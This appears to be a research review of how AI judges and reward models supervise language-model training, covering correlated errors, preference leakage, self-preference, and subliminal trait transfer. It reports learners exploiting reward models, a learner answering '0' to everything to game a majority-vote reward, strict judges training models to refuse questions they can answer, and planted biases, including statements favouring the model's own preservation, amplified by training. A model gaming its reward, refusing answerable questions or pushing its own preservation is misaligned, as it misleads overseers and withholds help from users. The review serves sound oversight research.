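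Training directly on the expert's scores raised the learner's score by 39 points out of 100 but needed on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. This 39-point gain is the performance gap, so recovering 80 per cent of it means gaining about 31 points. The baseline here is the untrained learner, whereas Kenton and colleagues start from a learner already trained with a judge, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

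| How the reward model learned from the expert | Gap recovered | Expert assessments needed, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | Only a few, to decide when to stop |
| A rubric in its prompt, revised during training | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller number of written assessments | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a larger number of written assessments | 100% | 3 times fewer |

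In the smallest fine-tuning run, the reward model trained on 3,000 expert assessments at the start and 1,500 new ones after every 500 steps. It learned to write an assessment before giving a score and stayed fixed between updates. The new assessments covered the learner's latest stories, so they could correct errors in the reward model that the learner had begun to exploit.

When Ye and Benton trained the reward model only on the expert's scores, the learner began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as in the larger fine-tuning run. A likely reason is that a score of 62, unlike a written assessment, doesn't show whether the plot or the style lost points, so the reward model may learn to reward a feature that merely tends to accompany good stories. In a further test, the expert's comments alone worked as well as its comments and scores together.

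However, the score-only model also gave its score without first writing an assessment. Reasoning before scoring can by itself make a judge harder to exploit, so the experiment does not isolate the value of the expert's comments.

The expert was also much stronger than the learner, so the study shows how to use scarce supervision more efficiently, not how a weak supervisor can train a stronger learner. The expert's score was the final measure of success, so a learner that exploited a weakness in Opus 4.1 would have appeared to improve. In a second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap there with a tenth as many assessments, although the uncorrected reward model already recovered 39 per cent of it.

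### Where people remain in the loop

Each of these designs still depends on human judgement, but at different points:

| Design | What people decide | What runs without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Critic for human raters | Which comments are valid, and the final rating | Writing the critiques |
| Constitutional AI | The principles, and the labels for helpfulness | Critiques and labels for harmlessness |
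| Rubric-based rewards | The criteria and weights, unless a model writes them | The verdict on each criterion |
| Weak-critic distillation | The answer key, and what counts as a useful critique | Writing and filtering critiques |
| Debate | The judge's instructions and the limits on the debaters | Each argument and verdict |
| Corrected reward model | Assessments of a sample of answers (a model did this in the experiments) | All scores between corrections |

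As people move from rating single answers to setting the rules, each of their decisions affects many more updates, and one badly worded principle can affect thousands of answers.

People also have to notice when a design fails. Kenton and colleagues added the word limit only after seeing the critic win almost every debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before debate is used for rewards. The audit would test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In areas such as research planning, where no program can mark the answers, experts would have to label the audit's test cases.

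### What frontier laboratories report

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production, though they acknowledge progress in limited experiments. To address the volume of AI-written research and code, they propose requiring staff to explain selected pieces of work to independent auditors without AI help. Work on a piece would stop if nobody could explain it.

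The laboratories have published accounts of related methods:

- In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company announced that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into the process by which people label its training data.
- OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a reward that checks answers against simple written statements about desired and undesired behaviour. The company has used such rewards in safety training since the launch of GPT-4.
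- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and paid workers who choose between answers. Other Claude models summarised tens of thousands of transcripts from reinforcement learning so that staff could look for reward hacking and other unexpected behaviour.

These accounts do not contradict Bodkin and colleagues. Rule-based rewards automate judgements that people can make themselves, and the transcript review looks for problems in training without supplying the reward. The plan for CriticGPT comes closest to a counterexample, because the critic was meant to help people find errors they would otherwise miss. But the work had only begun when it was announced, and in that design a person still gives the final rating. Laboratories may also use training methods they have not documented publicly.

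## How a supervisor comes to share the learner's errors

A supervisor weaker than its learner can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. If it makes the same mistakes, it approves the very answers that training should discourage. This can come about in four ways:

- the supervisor and the learner start from the same base weights;
- their developers pretrained them on overlapping text;
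- one of them trained on the other's outputs;
- the supervisor is a reward model fitted to answers that the learner itself produced.

### Why an accuracy test misses shared errors

Suppose a judge marks four-option questions by working out its own answer and approving the learner's answer if the two match. The judge is wrong on 20 per cent of questions and the learner on 25 per cent. If the judge's errors are independent of the learner's and fall evenly on the three wrong options, it approves 0.20 / 3, or about 7 per cent, of the learner's wrong answers.

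Now suppose the judge shares 60 per cent of the learner's errors, choosing the same wrong option each time. If the learner misses 250 of 1,000 questions, the judge repeats 150 of those errors and therefore approves those answers. If it also makes 50 other errors, its total is 200, as before, and its accuracy is still 80 per cent.

When the judge shares the learner's error, training pushes the learner toward the wrong answer. If three of four rollouts give the shared wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the judge assigns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and the right one −1.73. More rollouts don't help, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. A majority vote of five judges also fails if most of them share the error.

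### A measure of shared errors

Plain agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate are both right on 81 per cent of questions. At 50 per cent accuracy, the figure is only 25 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduce a measure called CAPA, which counts only the agreement beyond chance:

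κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The measure averages this over all questions. Chance agreement is

p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · average of 1 / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

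For the judge and learner above, if each gives its chosen option a probability of 1, chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 / 3 ≈ 0.617. If their errors are independent, κ is 0. With the shared errors, if the judge's 50 other errors fall on questions that the learner gets right, the two agree on 85 per cent of questions, and κ is (0.85 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617) ≈ 0.61. Two models that were each 90 per cent accurate and had the same 85 per cent agreement would have a κ of only about 0.20.

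Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Similar errors also limit what a stronger learner can gain from a weaker supervisor. The researchers trained larger models on smaller models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The learner gained more on tasks where the two models differed more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After they accounted for the models' difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35, so much of the effect may come from accuracy. These results are correlational, and the similarity measure requires questions with fixed answer options.

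### How judges overrate weaker and related models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

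This 60 per cent leaves out questions that only one model missed, so it differs from the 60 per cent in the example above. If a judge missed half of the questions that its learner missed, and chose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of that half, it would approve 30 per cent of the learner's wrong answers.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In the example, the judge would score the learner at 85 per cent, the rate at which the two agree, although the learner's true accuracy is 75 per cent. If their errors were independent, the score would be 62 per cent, so the shared errors account for the inflation.

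Judges also underrated models that were more accurate than they were. If the learner reached 95 per cent accuracy while the judge stayed at 80, the two could agree on at most 85 per cent of questions. In training, the learner would lose reward on questions that it now answered correctly but the judge still got wrong.

The same bias appears when a judge marks written answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to 8,707 exam-style questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51 per cent against 41. Across the models tested, scores rose with similarity to the judge. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

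### The same base weights and overlapping pretraining data

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which may also be the learner's starting point. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models each had the same leanings as the reward models built on them.

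To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained new reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both with that much data.

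These are differences in values rather than factual errors, and the tests used very short answers. The results still suggest a problem when a learner and its reward model share a base model. Both would be biased in the same direction, so the reward would do little to correct the learner. The KL penalty would not correct it either, because the reference model is normally an earlier copy of the learner.

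The effect of overlapping pretraining data is harder to isolate because most developers do not publish their data. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and, where known, architecture. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. Shared training data could explain such results, but so could an undisclosed connection or a tempting wrong option. In the coat problem, for example, two unrelated models could both answer $80 because it is an easy mistake to make.

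### Preference leakage

Developers often fine-tune a small model on text that a large model wrote, then use the large model to judge the small one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge favours the small model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model, the student, on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against one another.

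The leakage score compares two judges. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives that student 40 per cent, the average is 50, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. The score is the mean of this excess and the corresponding excess for Gemini's student. For students based on Mistral-7B, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

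| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, even when each judged its own student. It also fell, to 5.2 per cent, when the students trained on a large model's preferences between answers instead of imitating its answers.

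When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. The answers did have distinctive features, since a small classifier trained for the task named the right student 82.4 per cent of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, so the judges apparently responded to an inherited style without identifying its source.

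Li and colleagues compared finished models and did not use the judges' verdicts as rewards. If the verdicts were used that way, a learner fine-tuned on the judge's text would start with features that the judge overrates, before the judge's scores passed on any hidden traits. Reinforcement learning could then make those features more common, as it did with the rubric-related phrases that a science learner had learned from its teacher.

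### Self-preference and how to measure it

If the judge and the learner are copies of the same model, the judge is grading its own model's answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models for bias towards their own answers. To separate bias from quality, they used only pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model picked a designated answer when other models had written both.

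Of 20 models acting as judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, a bias of −23 points. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Having judges compare five aspects of the answers separately reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

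The baseline averages over the styles of many models, so a judge that rates long answers highly and also writes them would appear to favor its own work, even if it gave that work no special treatment. A learner copied from that judge would receive an inflated reward whether the judge favored its own work or just long answers.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questions how earlier studies measured self-preference. Those studies often counted a judge's votes for its own answer as bias when that answer was wrong or inferior. But a judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to compare two answers to it. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and judges voted for the replacements almost as often. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6 per cent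 of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

The control can also reverse conclusions about which models are biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with the combined verdict of three other models and found that small models were the most biased, with a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. In the re-analysis, the smallest model gave its own inferior answers 49.8 per cent of its vote, but it gave other models' inferior answers just as much, so it was probably guessing. The 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior answers only 22.3 per cent, but this was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

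Some self-preference therefore remains after the control, notably in larger Qwen2.5 models and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same objection applies less to the results from Yang and colleagues, because they also compare how each judge treats its own answers with how it treats others'. Together, the two studies suggest that self-preference is real in some models but is not a general property of language-model judges.

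A judge that approves wrong answers because it cannot solve the problem damages training as much as one that favours its own work, though the two need different remedies. Rewriting answers to disguise their author may reduce self-preference, but it can't help a judge that doesn't know which answer is right.

### A learner that shapes its own reward model

In RLHF, people or models usually compare answers that the learner wrote, so the learner influences what the reward model can learn. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows most clearly how this can lead the reward model to reward the learner's own bias. Despite the name, this can happen without the learner intending it or knowing that it is in training.

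The researchers planted the initial fault. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of its answers were good and contained the word "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. From there they followed the ordinary procedure:

1. The learner wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair.
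2. In 41.21 per cent of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI". In 0.12 per cent, only the rejected one did.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. When two new answers had similar content, it gave the one with "AI" the higher score 76.9 per cent of the time.
4. They trained the learner against this reward model with PPO. The share of its answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4 to 100 per cent.

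When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. The reward model learned the opposite preference because each label records only which answer won, and not the reason. Human labels had a similar imbalance, favouring the word in 36.05 per cent of pairs and going against it in 1.31 per cent.

Selection without further training also amplified the bias. When the researchers sampled 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the share containing "AI" rose from 20 to 60 per cent. The same selection amplified nine other planted biases, including promotion of brands, sexist claims and statements in favour of the model's own preservation. The bias grew even without the trigger phrase, but not when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. A weak link between bias and quality raised it from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent.

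The biased reward model is only part of the cause. Four independent reward models gave lower scores to answers containing the word "AI" than to otherwise similar answers, but training with them still increased the word's use because this learner's better answers contained it. To isolate the reward model's contribution, Hahm and colleagues fitted new reward models to the skewed preferences and used them to train ordinary learners without the planted link between better answers and the word. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The reward model therefore passed on some of the bias, but the rise to 100 per cent probably depended on the planted link.

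None of the usual defences limited the bias without also holding back the improvement in quality. The researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model on the improved learner's answers, which largely suppressed the bias by the fifth round but also slowed the improvement in quality, because the two were closely linked. Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking either let the bias grow to 100 per cent or limited it but lost much of the gain in quality. It is not yet known whether ordinary training ever creates such a link without anyone planting it.

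### Judges from another family

The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a different company or model family. This should help most with errors that come from inherited text and style, since leakage fell sharply as the judge and the writer became less closely related. It helps less with errors that models share for other reasons. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Avoiding both would remove only part of the gap between the average agreement of 42 per cent and the 13 per cent expected by chance.

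*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a more radical change, using a different kind of judge. Decision models read an answer and a rubric and return only a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing reasoning. The researchers compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, using human ratings as the reference.

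One test used Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of answers rated on scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time. The expected figure was 50.3 per cent, based on how often each judge gave that verdict to other answers with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

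Combining the two kinds of judge therefore added little accuracy. The researchers used a decision model's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases to a fast language model. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Pooling the judges' verdicts did not reliably beat the most accurate judge.

These figures probably overstate how often judges are wrong together in general, because they cover only the most confident errors. The excess over the expected rate was smaller across all of Jev's errors. Where several people had rated an answer, they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of a vague criterion. The Decider is also not fully independent of the language models, because its training code uses labels from a model closely related to the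 OpenAI judge.

The fact that a judge and a learner come from different companies or have different designs is therefore weak evidence that the judge will catch that learner's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates against verified answers for each pair of model and judge. Before a training run, developers could collect answers from the learner that they know are wrong and measure how many each candidate judge approves.

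## Which of the supervisor's errors pass into the learner

Users will mostly ask questions that the judge never graded, so it matters which of the judge's errors affect the learner's answers outside the training set. Two studies from late 2026 measured this. One examined verdicts that a person could check and find wrong, and the other a preference visible only as slight statistical differences in a judge's scores.

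### A reward for saying "I don't know"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained learners to answer short factual questions from memory or to reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the grader had a more than 50% chance of accepting the answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer can make wrong answers much rarer without a severe loss of performance.

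The learners were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A run normally used 750 training questions and 120 steps of GRPO, so the learner saw each question about five times. The 814 runs differed mainly in the grader. Some used an answer key, and others used one of five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw only the question and the learner's answer. Other runs used the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that could see the reference answer, or artificial graders with errors placed by hand.

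Each open judge gives a probability that the answer is correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. Learners trained this way answered nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained learner's answers, which they call the 35% cut.

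A judge this strict has to reject many correct answers. About 83 per cent of Llama's answers were correct, so accepting only 35 per cent means rejecting at least 58 per cent of the correct ones (1 − 35/83). The judge's biases determine which ones it rejects. At this acceptance rate its threshold was about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

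### Why errors about single answers stay with their question

If a judge accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training makes the learner more likely to give that answer to this question. But the question contains no information about which other wrong answers the judge would accept.

Yue and Vance tested this with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35 per cent of all possible wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the learner's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 per cent of those to new questions, which is what chance would give. The effect on new questions was slightly larger with real judges. A judge accepted its own learner's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

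Little of a grader's correct knowledge passes into the learner either. The researchers compared trained learners with an untrained one that followed a simple rule. It answered each new question 32 times and abstained on the questions where the fewest answers agreed. It abstained as often overall as the trained learner did. They scored both with correct verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100, called the true reward. Learners trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was statistically significant. The three graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Training still saves computation, because the trained learner needs one answer instead of 32 to decide whether to abstain.

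A reward can only select among answers that the learner already gives, and it cannot supply facts about questions outside the training set. What can spread is a rule based on something visible in the question or in the form of the answer. The researchers compared different errors by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
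|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of each type of question | 4% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Rejected the same right answers as a real judge | 26% |
| Accepted long answers even when wrong | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

Picking up a supervisor's stylistic habits can help the learner. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer one dataset in full sentences, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

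### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the Qwen judge at the 35% cut rejected 11 of those answers. Correct answers therefore received an average reward of about 0.08, while "I don't know" received 0.5.

Suppose the learner is asked for the capital of Yugoslavia, and six of eight rollouts answer "Belgrade" while two answer "I don't know". If the judge wrongly rejects "Belgrade", the rewards are six 0s and two 0.5s, and GRPO gives each "Belgrade" an advantage of −0.58 and each "I don't know" +1.73. If the judge accepts "Belgrade", the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight rollouts answer "Belgrade", their rewards are equal and the group has no effect, so the learner probably learns to abstain on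 harder questions first.

The researchers then asked for the capitals of 270 former and 65 present-day states, none of them in the training set. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known and 1 per cent of the present-day ones. Qwen refused 82 and 4 per cent, respectively. Strictness alone explains part of this. Among learners trained with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, those that abstained about as often refused 54 per cent of the former-state capitals (Llama) and 18 per cent (Qwen).

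To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judges in training with fixed copies of their rejections, then changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers. The strict copy came from a Mistral judge at the 35% cut. The lenient copy came from the Qwen judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

| Former-state answers rejected | Llama, strict copy | Qwen, strict copy | Llama, lenient copy |
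|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% refused | 15% | 5% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% | – |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each percentage is the share of new questions about known capitals of former states that the learner refused to answer. With the lenient copy, 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 per cent. Each figure comes from only two or three runs, but all three lenient runs in which the answers were rejected had far higher refusal rates than the three in which they were accepted.

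The learner also applied the pattern more rigidly than the judge, turning a difference of degree into a nearly absolute rule. Twenty-five of the former-state capitals that Llama knew would have passed the Qwen judge at the 35 per cent cut, yet the trained learner refused 95 per cent of them. The judge would have rejected 14 per cent of the present-day capitals, but the learner refused almost none.

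Training had changed Llama's willingness to name the capitals but left its knowledge of them almost intact. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", so that Llama had to give an answer, it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the former states it had refused to answer about.

The effect extended beyond former states. Llama learners trained with strict judges refused to answer 83 per cent of the new "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and consistently. The figure was 42 per cent for learners trained with equally strict random rejections and 3 per cent for those trained with the answer key.

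Developers could instead leave the judge lenient and raise the reward for "I don't know". Yue and Vance tried a reward of 0.85. They did not divide by the standard deviation, because that division can cancel the increase. The blind spot disappeared, but the judge still rewarded many wrong answers. The Qwen learner answered 33 per cent of new questions wrongly with the Qwen judge and 16 per cent with the answer key.

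### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

Only 11 of the 750 PopQA test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew. If it refuses all 11, its abstention rate rises by 1.5 percentage points. Each refusal scores 0.5 instead of 1, so the true reward falls by 11 × 0.5 / 750, or about 0.7 points out of 100. Changes this small are easy to miss, even though Llama would have stopped answering a whole category of questions it could answer correctly.

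Strict judges also changed which categories the learners' refusals fell into, without raising the total. Across the three datasets, learners trained with judges at the 35% cut refused to give 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for learners trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate.

The results for Llama on PopQA show how an ordinary choice of threshold can go wrong:

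| Grader | Abstained | Answered wrongly | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 11% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 12% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold of 0.5 | 1% | 18% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 26% | 6% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 61% | under 1% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Vote of five judges, 35% cut | 65% | under 1% | 67.6 | 95% |
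| Learner's own vote | 20% | 7% | 82.9 | 11% |

A developer who saw only the first three columns of results might well prefer the fourth row to the third, because it has a third as many wrong answers and almost the same reward. The loss of former-state capitals at this setting ranges from 10 to 68 per cent between runs. It also depends on the judge, since at the same leniency Llama loses only 3 per cent of them with the Gemma judge and 7 per cent with the OLMo judge.

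The loss sometimes shows in the averages. With the lenient copy, rejecting the 12 answers lowered the reward measured by the answer key from 74.1 to 71.4, more than the researchers had predicted. A developer with an answer key and a comparison run might notice that drop, but could not tell from it which category was missing.

### Why a vote of five judges failed

Yue and Vance also had the five open judges decide by majority vote, and set the thresholds so that the vote accepted 35 per cent of answers. The vote separated right from wrong answers better than any single judge. It still rejected 10 of Llama's 12 former-state answers and 11 of Qwen's. Llama refused to name 95 per cent of the capitals it had known, and Qwen refused to name 85 per cent.

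The judges' errors were too strongly correlated for the vote to remove them. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer at this cut, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. Gaps in the judges' knowledge explain little of this. On TriviaQA, another of the three datasets, the Qwen judge could answer 67 to 81 per cent of the questions where it rejected a right answer. A looser vote rejected only two to four of the 12 former-state answers, but the researchers did not train a learner with it.

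An answer key can cause a similar loss. On the third dataset, NQ-open, the key compared answers with short reference texts and marked 37 to 39 per cent of the correct ones as wrong. These errors occurred on all kinds of question, so the learners became reluctant to answer in general. Llama abstained on 70 per cent of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. In those four runs, training had also damaged the answers themselves. When the researchers blocked refusals, the learners were right only 4 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the untrained model.

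### The learner's own vote as the reward

If a grader's knowledge hardly carries over to new questions, a grader without outside knowledge might work as well. Before training, Yue and Vance had the learner answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This took 24,000 short answers and required no judge.

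Across six combinations of learner and dataset, average true reward with the learner's own vote as the grader was within 0.2 points of that with the answer key (95 per cent interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above). Stronger graders raised it further above the vote's result, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 with the judge that saw the reference. Llama refused to give 11 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 9 per cent.

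The vote did noticeably worse for Qwen on TriviaQA, 3.4 points below the answer key. The learner was overconfident there, and answers with 20 to 25 matching votes were right only 47 per cent of the time. Requiring 27 matching votes removed the gap, but developers still need some labelled questions to choose this number.

Majority votes have failed in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B learner was giving "0" as its final answer to unrelated science problems by step 846. All its rollouts agreed, so each earned the full reward, even when the reasoning before the "0" contained the right answer.

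Yue and Vance avoided this trick by collecting the votes once, before training. A learner that later answered "0" to every question would earn reward only on questions where "0" had been its original majority answer. Their runs were also short. A fixed vote cannot correct an error that most of the original answers shared.

### A hidden preference carried by scores

A judge can also influence a learner even when none of its verdicts look wrong. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. In the first experiments, learners trained on number sequences from a teacher that liked a certain animal came to prefer that animal too. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a judge's choices between pairs of answers can also carry a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether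 the scores in ordinary GRPO are enough to pass on a trait.

The learners, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was a copy of the learner's original model that the researchers had fine-tuned or prompted to prefer one animal, with prompts such as "You love elephants". It scored each list by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that list. The learner never saw text from the judge, and a filter gave any list containing the animal's name the lowest reward in the group.

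GRPO also changes a learner's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained learners in pairs, starting from the same weights and using the same prompts. One had a judge that preferred, say, sloths, and the other had a judge that preferred lemurs. For each learner they measured the preference margin, which is the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" across 40 test items. Transfer after 80 steps is

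S = ½ · [(change in margin with the sloth judge) − (change in margin with the lemur judge)]

In one set of eight pairs, the margin changed by −0.59 with the sloth judge and −0.77 with the lemur judge. Both learners moved away from sloths, but the one with the sloth judge moved less, so S is +0.09. Looking only at the learner with the sloth judge would have suggested that the judge's preference had the opposite effect.

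The researchers tested 48 combinations of two learners, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the learner wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, and an 18th narrowly missed that threshold. Six of the 17 used numbers only. Transfer cannot be ruled out in the rest, because the differences between runs were large compared with the effect.

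The effect was small, with S averaging 0.035 across the 18 cells. This changes the ratio between the two names' probabilities by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one learner gives the two animals equal probability, the other favours the judge's animal by about 52 to 48. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two, but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

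### Four stages from the judge's scores to the learner's answers

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them:

- **Emission:** the judge's preference must affect its scores. It did in 45 of the 46 remaining cells. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the animal in the prompt also shifted their preference for larger or smaller numbers.
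- **Absorption:** the lists that the judge favours must be ones whose reinforcement also moves the learner's preference towards that animal.
- **Transfer:** these small pushes must add up during training, even though the learner's lists keep changing.
- **Behaviour:** the shift must reach the words the learner would actually use. In one cell the preference moved on the test items, but the capitalised singular name, the usual form of a direct answer, did not.

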